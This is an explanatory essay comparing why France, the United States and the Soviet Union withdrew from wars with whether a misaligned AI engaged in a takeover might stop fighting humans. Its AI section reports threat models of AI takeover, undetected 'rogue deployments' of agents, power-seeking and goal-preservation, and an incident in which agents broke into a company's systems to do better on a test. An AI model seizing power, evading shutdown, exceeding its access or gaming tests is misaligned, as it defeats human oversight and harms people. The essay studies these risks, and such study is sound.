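# Why imperial powers tired of wars and withdrew, and whether a misaligned AI could lose interest in humans

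## War weariness and the question about an AI

Several of the strongest states of the twentieth century gave up wars that they were not losing on the battlefield. France left Algeria in 1962, the United States ended its combat operations in Vietnam in 1973, and the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. Each of these armies had far better weapons than its opponents, won most of the large engagements and could have stayed. A common explanation is war weariness, a declining willingness among the public, the soldiers or the rulers to continue a war. Some researchers fear that a future artificial intelligence (AI) system could turn against humans and overpower them. Such a system would have no voters, conscripts or grieving families to tire of the conflict, and it is not obvious whether anything else could make it stop.

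The withdrawals puzzled scholars because they broke the rule that the more powerful side wins a war, which Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, traces back to the Greek historian Thucydides. The political scientist Andrew Mack, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), took Algeria and Vietnam as proof that the rule can fail. Mack noted that imperial armies had quickly crushed local resistance in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that the two world wars strengthened the belief that superior force brings victory. He argued that the outcome changed in the later wars because the invaded people were fighting for their survival and the invader was not. A war in which one side is far stronger materially and does not risk its survival is called an asymmetric conflict.

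Scholars also use "war weariness" to mean a reluctance to start new wars after an old one has ended. Levy and Morgan (1986), in *The War-Weariness Hypothesis*, tested whether wars between great powers left their participants less willing to fight for several years afterwards. Pickering (2002), in *War-Weariness and Cumulative Effects*, called the results of such studies mixed. He expected a run of defeats to make a state less willing to send its forces abroad, and a run of victories to make it more willing. Across 66 states between 1946 and 1996, interventions became more frequent as victories accumulated, but also as defeats did. So a state that tires of one war is not necessarily tired of war in general, and may just want to use its army elsewhere.

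### Three ways a war stops being worth fighting

A government deciding whether to fight on can compare what it would get by continuing with what it would get by stopping. The stake is what a side would gain by winning, or lose by giving up. The cost is what the war will still take in lives, money and political support (what it has taken already is gone either way). The outside option is what the forces and money spent on the war would bring if the government used them elsewhere. Write p for the chance of winning, S for the stake, C for the remaining cost and O for the outside option. Continuing then makes sense as long as

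p × S − C > O

Suppose that the chance of winning is 80 per cent, the stake is worth 100 units, the remaining cost is 30 and the outside option is worth 40. Continuing brings 80 − 30 = 50, which is more than 40, so the government fights on. Now change one number at a time:

- The cost rises from 30 to 45. Continuing brings only 35.
- The stake shrinks from 100 to 80, say because the colony's mines are running out. Continuing brings 64 − 30 = 34.
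- The outside option improves from 40 to 55. The war still brings 50, but the same forces would now do more good elsewhere.

Any one of these changes is enough to make stopping the better choice, and the chance of winning is 80 per cent throughout. This is how a power can win most of its battles and still have good reason to leave. (The chance of winning can fall too, of course, but then the war is going badly in the ordinary way and there is no puzzle.)

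When people talk about war weariness, they mostly mean the cost of the war. The outside option is a separate reason to withdraw, since a government with fresh troops and a calm public can still leave a war if a more important front opens elsewhere. To reprioritize is to move effort from a war to another aim because that aim now offers more. For a people fighting for its existence, S is so large that no likely change in the other numbers would make withdrawal the better choice, which gives the weaker side in an asymmetric conflict its staying power.

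### What a home public does in a war

The inequality doesn't specify who judges whether it holds. In a real state, the people who decide on a war are seldom the people who bear its burdens. Those burdens fall on the home public, the people in whose name the state fights, who can press their rulers to end the war or continue it.

When soldiers are killed or wounded, their families suffer in a way the ruler may not, which gives them a reason to object to the war. The public also supplies the soldiers and the money, and can withhold them. During the Vietnam War, some Americans refused induction, burned their draft cards or emigrated to Canada. Refusing to pay taxes is an older form of the same protest. Withholding soldiers or money makes a war harder to fight, whatever the government thinks of the protesters' arguments.

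The public can also replace the rulers, most obviously through elections. In Arreguin-Toft's (2001) summary of Mack's argument, frustrated publics force withdrawal in democracies and rival elites force it in authoritarian states. Merom, whose book on small wars covers France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon, argues that a state loses such a war at home once a large enough minority has turned it into a contest of ideas. New rulers may also have new aims. Portugal had long insisted that its African territories were an integral part of the nation, but the new government dropped that claim after the coup of 1974, as Mack recorded in a late addition to his article.

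The home public often restrains a war, but it can also prevent a retreat. Support for a leader tends to rise at the start of an international crisis, and a government that has called a war a matter of national honour will find it hard to come home with nothing. Withdrawal is hardest where there are settlers. Mack quotes the economist Arghiri Emmanuel, who argued that settlers profited so directly from colonialism that they came into conflict with their own mother countries and, in times of crisis, took up arms against them. A settler stands to lose his farm and his house and has few good alternatives, while the government in the capital may have concluded long ago that the colony is not worth the money. The possibility that settlers in Mozambique would declare independence on their own arose briefly in 1974, but ended when a large part of the white population left for Portugal and South Africa.

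### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), distinguishes misalignment from ordinary malfunction. A misaligned system is competent, more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

A takeover would mean misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power from humans. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described this outcome in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A United Nations scientific panel uses a lower threshold, "loss of control".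 According to the Hindustan Times, in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel defines this as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Such a loss of control could occur without leading to a takeover.

METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not make these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them, but expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

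Even people who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously disagree about how likely it is. According to Wells's report, Christiano put the chance at roughly 50 per cent within three years if development continues as fast as possible. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that an existential catastrophe of this kind (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) would happen by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. These are personal judgements based on different assumptions, and nobody can measure the probability directly. Whether an AI would give up a fight is a question only for systems more capable than today's, up to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such systems exist to observe, so what follows about them is argument.

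Suppose a misaligned AI is already fighting humans for control. The fight would use up computers, electricity and time, and carry some risk of destruction. But no separate population would suffer these losses and complain about them, so they would matter only as far as they set back the AI's own goals. Copies of the system could do the work of soldiers, and copies that share its goals would have little reason to desert. No election could remove it. However, it would also have no settlers to protect and no voters to punish it for a humiliating retreat. Having no public would remove some pressure to quit and some pressure to keep fighting, so it doesn't by itself show whether an AI would quit sooner or later than France did. The remaining question is whether an AI without public pressure could still be led to stop by what it loses in fighting, what is at stake, and what it could do instead.

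### Three meanings of losing interest

People who ask whether an AI might "lose interest" in humans can have quite different things in mind.

One possibility is that the AI never wanted what humans have, so strictly speaking it has no interest to lose. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. The system is misaligned and harmful, but it does not seek power over anyone. An AI might likewise have little reason to fight if its goal is satiable, meaning that it can fully meet the goal with limited resources and gains nothing from having more.

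But an AI may want power only as a means to other goals. Money, computers and influence help with almost any aim, so Carlsmith expects that a capable planner with bad goals will by default have a reason to acquire them. He offers this as an empirical claim that allows exceptions, such as a version of the grid system whose goals more power would not serve. He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AIs to play hide and seek. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps, but they learned to lock them away because the seekers could have used them to get over the hiders' walls. An AI could similarly take what humans own without caring about it, to keep humans from using it against the AI.

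In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. This is some evidence that today's systems can break rules for a narrow purpose without seeking power more broadly. It is weak evidence about more capable systems, which might find more uses for power.

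The AI may also want what humans have but decide that the fight is not worth the effort. This is the closest parallel to an imperial withdrawal. The AI loses interest in the strict sense, because it stops trying to subdue or remove humans when other uses of that effort serve its goals better. This can happen without any softening of the AI's character if the fight gets harder, the AI has less at stake, or it finds a better option.

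France could leave Algeria without much fear that Algeria would one day conquer it. An AI that left humans alone would face a greater risk, because they might later find a way to shut it down or build a rival AI to do so. Humans, in turn, would worry that an AI that stopped fighting today could be much stronger next year and start again. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which means that a settlement is hard to reach when one side may later become strong enough to break it. The problem raises the stakes of fighting now, and any halt in the fighting might be only a pause.

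The AI's goals might also change. A state's goals usually change when new people take power, as in Portugal in 1974. An AI has no political opposition to replace it, but further training or its own reasoning might change its goals. It might well try to prevent this, because a future version that no longer cares about a goal will do less to achieve it. Carlsmith, drawing on earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists protecting one's current goals among the things that are useful to agents with almost any aim.

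Humans would not have won in any of these cases. When the French army left Algeria, it went home and the Algerians got a state, but an AI has no home country to return to. It could stop attacking people and still keep the data centres, power stations and weapons, leaving humans to live on at its discretion. Christiano, in the lecture that Wells reported, said that a takeover would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if nobody died in it, and that many people might die soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep their environment habitable. People who worry about AI often make a comparison with chimpanzees, which Carlsmith finds suggestive but far from airtight. Humans are not at war with chimpanzees and mostly take no interest in them, but the chimpanzees' future still depends on human decisions.

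## Two withdrawals with voters at home: France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam

France fought in Algeria from November 1954 to March 1962, and American combat units fought in Vietnam from March 1965 until the ceasefire of January 1973. Both wars ended with an agreement that gave the opponent most of what it had fought for. Both powers held elections throughout and sent conscripts to the front, so if a tired public can end a war, the effect should be visible in these two cases. But leaders in Paris and Washington also had their own reasons to withdraw, involving money and other plans, and separating these from public pressure takes some care.

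### France in Algeria: who paid and who could say no

France conquered Algeria from 1830 onwards and came to govern the north as part of France itself. Giving it up therefore meant shrinking the national territory, unlike giving up the protectorates of Morocco and Tunisia in 1956. Le Figaro (2012) counts about 900,000 Europeans in Algeria, with all the rights of French citizens, and 8 million Muslims, most of them rural and poor. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its uprising on 1 November 1954, hardly anyone in French politics was ready to discuss independence.

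France increased its forces in Algeria in steps. A 1960 chronology in Tribune socialiste, the weekly of a small left-wing party that opposed the war, dates the first recall of reservists to May 1955, when the forces in Algeria reached 100,000 men. A week later the minister Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury ruled out any negotiating partner, inside the country or outside it. In August insurgents killed more than a hundred Europeans in the region of Constantine, and within ten days the government had recalled another 50,000 reservists and extended the service of soldiers already serving. By the end of 1956 France had about 400,000 soldiers in Algeria.

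Most of those soldiers came from families in mainland France with no property or relatives in Algeria. According to *Histoire de la guerre d'Algérie*, nearly two million soldiers crossed the Mediterranean between 1955 and 1962, most of the eligible men born between 1932 and 1943. About 25,000 of them died. Algerians died in far greater numbers, but they had no say in whether France kept fighting. Historians' estimates of Algerian deaths run to several hundred thousand, and the Algerian state's figure is 1.5 million.

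The settlers did have a say, and they used it to block a negotiated peace. In February 1956 the new prime minister, Guy Mollet, came to Algiers hoping for a settlement, and a crowd of Europeans pelted him with tomatoes. He dropped the liberal general he had chosen to govern Algeria and sent more troops instead. The French army museum, the Musée de l'Armée, describes a republic paralysed by 1958, with governments falling in May 1957, September 1957 and April 1958. When the next prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, mentioned the possibility of negotiating with the FLN, settlers held a massive demonstration in Algiers on 13 May 1958 and set up committees of public safety with the help of some servicemen. The president of the republic then called on Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader of the Free French, to form a government.

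The first time a French government leaned towards talks, the people who had the most to lose from a withdrawal brought that government down. They expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria French.

### The case for cutting losses

People on the right as well as the left argued that Algeria was not worth what it cost. In 1956 Raymond Cartier, a prominent reporter at the magazine Paris Match, published a series on French Africa in which he asked what the colonies brought in and what the money spent on them could do at home. His example was the Netherlands, which had lost Indonesia and grown richer. He asked whether the Dutch would be as well off if they had been building railways in Java instead of draining the Zuiderzee and modernising their factories. Cartier was writing mainly about the territories south of the Sahara, but readers soon applied his reasoning to Algeria. Because the argument is about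 other uses for the money, it applies even to a colony that is calm.

The sociologist Raymond Aron (1957) argued in his pamphlet *La Tragédie algérienne* that France should accept an Algerian state. He took seriously the official alternative, which was to make Algeria's Muslims fully French. That would mean extending French wages, schools and social benefits to a poor population that was growing much faster than France's, and seating a large bloc of Algerian deputies in the parliament in Paris. Aron doubted that French voters wanted any of this. He also concluded that resettling and compensating Algeria's Europeans would cost less than a war without end. Aron was a conservative liberal who wrote for Le Figaro, so it was hard to dismiss him as a sympathizer with the rebels.

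Jacques Soustelle, a former governor-general of Algeria, answered Aron within months in *Le drame algérien et la décadence française* (Soustelle, 1957). As its title suggests, he objected that a country that adds up the cost of its provinces and gives away the expensive ones is in decline, and that others will notice. Aron restated his position at twice the length in *L'Algérie et la République* (Aron, 1958). The two men disagreed more about how much was at stake than about the financial cost. Soustelle saw Algeria as part of what France was fighting to remain, so for him budget figures could not settle the question.

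From 1957 on, accounts of torture by the French army also divided the churches, the universities and the press over the morality of the war, and the government seized newspapers and books to limit the spread of these accounts. Merom treats this kind of domestic contest of ideas as the cause of defeat in small wars, although the critics were a minority when de Gaulle took office.

### De Gaulle's retreat from a winning position

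Historians still disagree about whether de Gaulle meant to leave Algeria when he took power in 1958, but his first measures suggested that he meant to stay. In October 1958 he announced the Constantine Plan, a five-year programme of jobs, housing and schools for Algeria's Muslims. According to a critical review in Tribune socialiste (1960), the promised growth of about 6 per cent a year would raise an ordinary peasant's income from 2,500 to 3,500 (old) francs a month over five years, and only if France carried out the plan in full. These figures support Aron's point about integration, since even a generous effort would leave most Algerians far poorer than the French for decades.

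The army, meanwhile, was doing better than at any time in the war. Electrified fences and minefields along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders cut the FLN's fighters off from their supplies. From February 1959 General Maurice Challe, the new commander, swept the mountains region by region with mobile reserves, and French officers estimated that the FLN's units inside Algeria lost about half their strength. That spring Challe assured a Spanish newspaper that military victory was a matter of months, according to a profile in Tribune socialiste (1961).

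On 16 September 1959, during that offensive, de Gaulle offered the Algerians self-determination. Once peace had returned, they would choose between complete independence, complete integration into France, and self-government in association with France. The government was making withdrawal possible even though its chance of winning had risen. De Gaulle would have had no need to make the offer if he had believed that military victory would settle the matter. It can also be read as an attempt to bargain from strength, and he plainly preferred association to independence.

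Settlers in Algiers understood this at once. In January 1960 they put up barricades, and about twenty people died when they and the gendarmes exchanged fire. The paratroopers sent to restore order stood by for days. De Gaulle then appeared on television in uniform. *Discours de Charles de Gaulle (29 janvier 1960)* (1960), from CVCE, an archive of European history in Luxembourg, shows how he tried to keep the army loyal. He said France was making the effort needed to defeat the rebellion but wanted a peace after which the drama could not start again. The barricades came down. In December 1960, while de Gaulle was touring the country, Muslims in Algiers filled the streets with FLN flags. After six years of war, French troops controlled the mountains, but the FLN could still bring out crowds in the capital.

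De Gaulle then bypassed the settlers and the officers and appealed directly to the public at home. In a referendum on 8 January 1961, about 75 per cent of those voting approved self-determination. On 11 April he told a press conference that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and that decolonisation was in France's interest and therefore its policy. He sarcastically wished enjoyment to any other power that wanted to take France's place there.

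De Gaulle's critics on the left did not believe his claim to have long accepted decolonisation. The leaders of the party that published Tribune socialiste (1961) professed astonishment at it and accused him of hesitation and double-dealing since 1958, including a threat to partition Algeria. The FLN's provisional government had just declined to attend talks planned for 7 April at Évian. According to Tribune socialiste's *La conférence de presse de Pierre Mendès France* (1961), Mendès France, who as prime minister had ended the French war in Indochina in 1954, complained that young men on both sides were dying every day for a peace that everyone knew had to come.

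Eleven days after de Gaulle's press conference, part of the army revolted. Challe, by now retired, and three other generals seized Algiers on the night of 21 April with a few regiments of professional paratroopers, to force Paris to keep Algeria. A Swiss diplomat in the city, whose report the Swiss archive Dodis has published, heard nothing unusual until about seven in the morning, when motorists began sounding their horns to the rhythm of "Algérie française". In a radio broadcast, de Gaulle asked soldiers to disobey the rebels. Conscripts all over Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and most stayed in barracks or got in the officers' way. Challe gave himself up, and by the early hours of 26 April the last paratroopers had abandoned their headquarters.

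The episode shows that a conscript army puts members of the home public in the war zone. The professional soldiers had built their careers on Algeria and were ready to fight for it, but the draftees wanted to go home. The generals could not hold Algeria without them.

Talks opened at Évian in May 1961 but soon stalled over the Sahara, where French companies had found oil in 1956. In September de Gaulle conceded that the desert would be Algerian, and the two sides signed the Évian Accords on 18 March 1962. French voters approved them in April by about 91 per cent, and Algerians voted almost unanimously for independence on 1 July. The Secret Army Organisation (OAS), a terrorist group of settlers and army deserters, carried out bombings and shootings in Algeria and France to wreck the agreement, and tried to assassinate de Gaulle. It failed to stop the withdrawal and helped to make life in Algeria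 impossible for the Europeans, most of whom fled to France within the year. Many Algerians who had served with the French army could not take refuge there, and the victors killed thousands of them.

De Gaulle wanted France to have a nuclear force, an army fit for a European war and the leading place in the Common Market, which began in 1958. The war in Algeria tied up troops and officers that the new army needed, and it set much of Africa and Asia against France at the United Nations. Aymeric Durez, a scholar of international relations, argues that de Gaulle first tried to shift the balance of power at home and abroad in France's favour, and adapted to outside pressure when that failed.

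The pull of these other plans is easy to exaggerate, though. France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, while it had some 400,000 men in Algeria, so it could evidently develop the bomb and fight the war together for a time. At the same press conference at which de Gaulle called Algeria a loss, he reaffirmed that the tests there would go on, as CVCE's *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (Paris, 11 April 1961)* (1961) records. The Évian Accords let France keep its test sites for five years and a naval base near Oran for fifteen, and they protected its oil concessions. France carried out its last test in Algeria in 1966. It had worked out which parts of Algeria it still needed, and it got most of those by treaty without having to govern 8 million people.

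### The United States in Vietnam: a warning nobody wanted

The United States had no settlers in Vietnam and no claim to the land. Its stake in the war was its promise to defend the anti-communist government of South Vietnam against communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, and the army of North Vietnam. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, assigned weights to the American aims: 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 per cent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. By this rough estimate, little of the American stake was in Vietnam itself.

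In the summer of 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had to choose between losing South Vietnam and sending a large army. *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (Lorell and Kelley, 1985) reconstructs the decision from documents and interviews with thirteen former officials. George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, had watched the French fail in Indochina. On 21 July he showed the National Security Council a chart of public support falling as American casualties rose during the Korean War, and warned that the same would happen again. His colleagues were not persuaded, because polls showed strong support for the war and they thought the cause important enough to sustain it. None of them expected losses on the scale that followed. General Wallace Greene of the Marines told Johnson that the war might take five years and 500,000 troops,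 and that he thought the American people would back the president.

Fear for the country's reputation was a major reason for the decision. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote to Johnson on 1 July that the American commitment was the main pillar of world peace, and that if it became unreliable, the communist powers would draw conclusions that would almost certainly lead to a catastrophic war. On that view, every other country that relied on an American guarantee was also at stake in Vietnam. Johnson also feared an outcry at home if he "lost" Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, remembered that the president saw an early defeat as the only alternative and put off the question of what to do if the war became a heavy burden.

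Fighting for a reputation puts more of that reputation at stake. Henry Kissinger, who would soon take Bundy's old job as national security adviser, argued in a January 1969 article that sending half a million Americans had settled the question of Vietnam's importance, because confidence in American promises now depended on the result. A power that reasons this way finds it harder to leave with each year it stays, regardless of what the place was worth at the start.

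### Tet, the advisers and the gold crisis

By the end of 1967 the United States had about 485,000 troops in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had lost faith in the strategy. In November he advised Johnson to send no more men, halt the bombing of the North and look for ways to reduce American casualties. Johnson refused to halt the bombing but agreed to a review of how to reduce casualties. He saw no reason to send more men at that point, but did not want to announce a limit.

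On 31 January 1968, during Tet, the lunar new year, the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese launched simultaneous attacks on almost every major city in South Vietnam, including an attack on the American embassy in Saigon. American and South Vietnamese forces drove them out of every city but Hue within days and inflicted enormous losses. Lorell and Kelley describe the offensive as a military failure for the attackers. The Wire disputes this, arguing that the reports reaching Washington from Saigon at the time were bleak and that the claim of a great American victory came later. Either way, Americans who had heard for months that the war was going well learned that the enemy could strike anywhere in South Vietnam.

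At the end of February the generals asked for 206,756 more troops, which would have brought the total to more than 730,000 and forced Johnson to call up the reserves. The Joint Chiefs wanted the men partly to refill units elsewhere in the world that Vietnam had depleted, which many officials in Washington didn't realise. Johnson told his incoming secretary of defence, Clark Clifford, to study the request. Clifford's civilian staff forecast 1,300 to 1,400 American casualties a month, more defiance of the draft and a possible domestic crisis on an unprecedented scale. The task force recommended sending 22,000 men, according to the Miller Center's *The turning point*, and Johnson approved 13,500.

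Money was running short in the same weeks. The United States had promised foreign central banks an ounce of gold for every 35 dollars. The war sent dollars abroad and fed inflation at home, so holders of dollars began to doubt the promise and rushed to buy gold while the price held. On 9 March, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow reported to him that a committee of financiers considered a tax increase essential and unanimously opposed raising the price of gold (Rostow 1968, in *The Gold Issue*, reproduced by the World Gold Council). Six days later the London gold market closed at Washington's request. Sending 200,000 more men would have made these problems worse. Henry Fowler, the treasury secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Economic consequences of meeting the troop requests in 1968* (1981) that he must have told Clifford how much the extra troops would add to an already alarming deficit. The Wilson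 Quarterly's *The Forgotten Economic Crisis of '68* quotes Johnson, who later wrote that the monetary and budget problems were "constantly before us" in these discussions.

On 26 March, Johnson met with the Wise Men, a group of former senior officials who had backed the war almost unanimously in November. Most of them now told him to disengage. *The American Promise*, a textbook, reports that Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's secretary of state, summed up their view that the country could no longer do the job in the time it had left. Clifford remembered the president as shaken.

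The dates suggest that the Wise Men played a smaller role than the scene implies. Johnson had tentatively settled on the small troop increase by 22 March, four days before he met them. Notes of a three-hour lunch that day, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968*, list Fowler as present with Rusk and Clifford. So Johnson refused the generals' request because of the Pentagon review, the state of the Treasury and the polls. The Wise Men may have mattered more for the rest of his 31 March announcement, in which he partially halted the bombing, offered talks and said that he would not run for re-election. Even the LBJ Library's *The March 31st Speech* (2025), an official history of these weeks, lists the advisers' influence on him among the questions it set out to answer.

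### How casualties wear down support

The political scientist John Mueller gave the standard account of what had happened to American opinion. From August 1965 to May 1971 the Gallup organisation repeatedly asked whether the United States had made a mistake in sending troops to Vietnam. The share of people who supported the decision fell from 61 per cent to about 50 per cent in the spring of 1966, stayed there for a year, dropped below half in the spring of 1967 and ended at 28 per cent. Support for the Korean War had fallen steeply at first and then slowly, so the two curves look quite different. Mueller found that they became very similar when he plotted support against the total number of American casualties instead of against time. As Lorell and Kelley summarise the result, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold:

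support = a − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

where a is a constant that fixes the starting level. On this rule, going from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 costs a president 15 points. The same 9,000 casualties on top of an existing 100,000 cost him only about half a point. The first losses turn the doubtful against the war, and the people who are left need much more to change their minds. Mueller later saw the same shape in opinion about Iraq, in a passage quoted in *Mueller on Iraq*.

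The American public was tiring of the losses in Vietnam, though few of the people who turned against the war had lost anybody in it. In July 1967 the Harris organisation asked Americans how the war had affected their own family, job or finances, and a slight majority said it had not. Those who did report an effect most often named inflation. When Harris asked what troubled them most about the war, 31 per cent of the answers concerned casualties and killing, 12 per cent the lack of progress, 7 per cent the rising cost and only 1 per cent the unfairness of the draft.

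Mueller's rule has a statistical weakness. Total casualties can only rise during a war, as can its length, its financial cost and the number of broken promises, so a close fit between casualties and falling support doesn't prove that casualties caused the fall. Gartner and Segura reanalyzed Mueller's data in *War, casualties, and public opinion* and found that recent casualties matter as well as the total, particularly while losses are accelerating.

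*Success Matters* (Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver, 2006), a study of American opinion during the war in Iraq, gave a more basic reply. It argued that people weigh deaths against two beliefs, whether the war is right and whether it will succeed, and that expected success counts for most. The Korean War offers some support for this. According to History News Network, approval of that war fell from 66 per cent in August 1950 to 39 per cent in December, just after China had entered it and inflicted a series of defeats. Approval rose again when American forces recovered, although deaths had passed 20,000. Mueller's rule cannot account for any rise, though it can explain the fall, since China's entry also brought heavy casualties.

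Louis Klarevas objected to the evidence from Iraq in a published exchange of letters, *Correspondence*. The three authors had divided the casualties among three phases of the war, a split Klarevas called artificial. The causation may also run in reverse, because people who approve of a war for other reasons may tell a pollster that it will succeed.

The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests if people care about the cost still to come. Past casualties are the public's best guide to future ones, and people who expect early success expect the casualties to end soon. Ball, looking back on 1968, said that nobody was prepared to face a war that might bring five more years of losses, and that people were thinking of this prospect rather than counting out another 15,000 dead. Tet could therefore turn opinion even though the attackers lost, because it made Americans expect a longer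 war.

### Five more years, and the opening to China

Johnson's speech set a limit on the war but did not begin a withdrawal. American troop numbers kept rising to a peak of about 543,000 in April 1969, under the new president, Richard Nixon. The figures below, rounded from Defense Department and National Archives data, show the rise and decline.

| Year | US troops in Vietnam at year's end | US deaths in the year |
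|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 184,000 | 1,900 |
| 1966 | 385,000 | 6,400 |
| 1967 | 486,000 | 11,400 |
| 1968 | 536,000 | 16,900 |
| 1969 | 475,000 | 11,800 |
| 1970 | 335,000 | 6,200 |
| 1971 | 157,000 | 2,400 |
| 1972 | 24,000 | 800 |

More than 20,000 of the roughly 58,000 Americans who died in the Vietnam War did so after Nixon took office, when a majority already thought the war was a mistake. He wanted what he called "peace with honour", an exit that allies and rivals would not see as a defeat. He handed the ground fighting to the South Vietnamese army and brought American troops home in stages, while the air force kept bombing. He also phased out the draft. The army had called up about 382,000 men in 1966. At the end of 1969 a lottery replaced most of the local draft boards' discretion over whom to call up. The intake fell to about 50,000 in 1972, and conscription ended in 1973.

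These measures addressed the public's complaint by reducing the number of men drafted and killed each month. They also let the war continue, because Americans would tolerate losses at the 1971 level but not at the 1968 level. When Nixon appeared to be widening the war again by sending troops into Cambodia in the spring of 1970, protests closed hundreds of universities and Congress began to restrict what he could do there. He still won re-election in November 1972 with about 61 per cent of the vote.

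The American stake in Vietnam also changed. In 1965 keeping China out of South-East Asia was one of Johnson's reasons to fight, but the officials whom Lorell and Kelley interviewed generally agreed that the danger of Chinese intervention was also the most important limit on how hard to fight. By 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border, and Mao Zedong's government had reasons to want better relations with Washington. Kissinger flew to Beijing in secret in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. A communist Vietnam now looked much less like an outpost of a hostile China. In June 1972 Kissinger told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that if the United States could live with a communist government in China, it should be able to accept one in Indochina.

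The United States also had less reputation at stake. McNaughton's 70 per cent had depended on what rivals would conclude from an American defeat, and China, one of the two main rivals, was now hosting the president. But the opening to China also made escalation less risky for a few months. Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours in May 1972 and bombed Hanoi heavily in December, and China did not intervene.

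The United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the Viet Cong's provisional government signed the Paris agreement on 27 January 1973. American troops left within sixty days and the North released its American prisoners. In 1969 Nixon had demanded that the North Vietnamese army leave the South when the Americans did, but the agreement let it stay. He had privately promised South Vietnam's president to strike back with full force if the North broke the terms. In June 1973 Congress stopped him from keeping that promise by banning spending on American combat in or over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia after 15 August. American forces did not return when North Vietnam took Saigon in April 1975.

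### Voters, leaders or the enemy

Raymond Aron wrote that in the quarrels that follow the break-up of an empire, "the facts never decide the issue". The *Paris Letter* (1957) of an American magazine quoted this line during the Algerian war. In these two cases, the facts do narrow the issue a little.

De Gaulle offered Algeria self-determination in September 1959, sixteen months before the French electorate first got to vote on it. This order suggests that public opinion did not drive the withdrawal, though the voters' support did protect him against the settlers and officers who had destroyed the previous republic when its leaders began to waver. But the public may already have changed its mind before he made the offer. The political scientist Hartmut Elsenhans argues in *Guerre française en Algérie* that de Gaulle represented France's change of mind more than he caused it. The 75 per cent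 vote at the first opportunity fits that view, since few leaders persuade a nation to give up its own territory in little more than a year.

The evidence that a leader's own judgement of what was worth keeping influenced the withdrawal is stronger for France than for the United States. De Gaulle said publicly that holding Algeria was no longer worth it, kept the test sites and the oil, and had other uses for the effort. However, he said this only after spending two years trying to find an alternative to independence, and a politician who has to give something up has a strong incentive to call it worthless. Johnson made no comparable judgement about Vietnam. He gave four reasons for refusing the generals their troops: a new enemy offensive seemed unlikely, the South Vietnamese army was improving, the country had serious financial problems, and public support was falling. The last two concern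 conditions at home, and he wrote afterwards that his biggest worry was division in the United States, not Vietnam itself.

Lorell and Kelley conclude that declining public support was decisive in 1968, and documents from the time support them on Johnson's decision. The rest of their account calls for more caution. They interviewed officials fourteen years later, and several could not remember Ball's 1965 warning. The study was also part of a US Air Force project on weapons that would keep American soldiers out of harm's way, and a finding that the public cannot bear casualties would help justify such weapons. Public opinion could also push toward escalation. In 1967 McNamara's staff feared that heavier losses would lead to irresistible demands to widen the war, perhaps even with nuclear weapons. Falling support probably doesn't end wars by itself, since the United States fought on for almost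 six years after support had dropped below half.

Both of the other explanations depend on the opponent's endurance, because French voters and American advisers would not have despaired of a war that was about to end. The FLN lost most of its battles in 1959 and could still fill the streets of Algiers in 1960. North Vietnam lost tens of thousands of men at Tet and launched another great offensive in 1972. Kissinger noted in his memoirs that the adversary in Vietnam could control the pace of the fighting and therefore the number of casualties on both sides, including the American casualties that decided opinion at home. Endurance does not explain the timing, since both opponents had held out for years before anyone in Paris or Washington gave way. The timing is explained by changes on the stronger side. France had a leader with other plans and the standing to face down the settlers. The United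 States faced a run on gold, an election year and, later, a new understanding with China.

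## Withdrawals by rulers who faced no voters: the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and older cases

The Soviet leaders who brought their army home from Afghanistan in February 1989 had never faced a contested national election. The country held its first in decades about six weeks later. Until 1985 they had also kept most news of the fighting out of the press, and in 1981 they even restricted what a soldier's gravestone could reveal about his death. Their withdrawal shows that voters are not the only reason strong states give up wars. Roman and Chinese emperors also gave up conquests, and they had even less to fear from public opinion. All of these rulers still faced pressure, because they needed other people to fight, govern and pay.

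### Six months that became nine years

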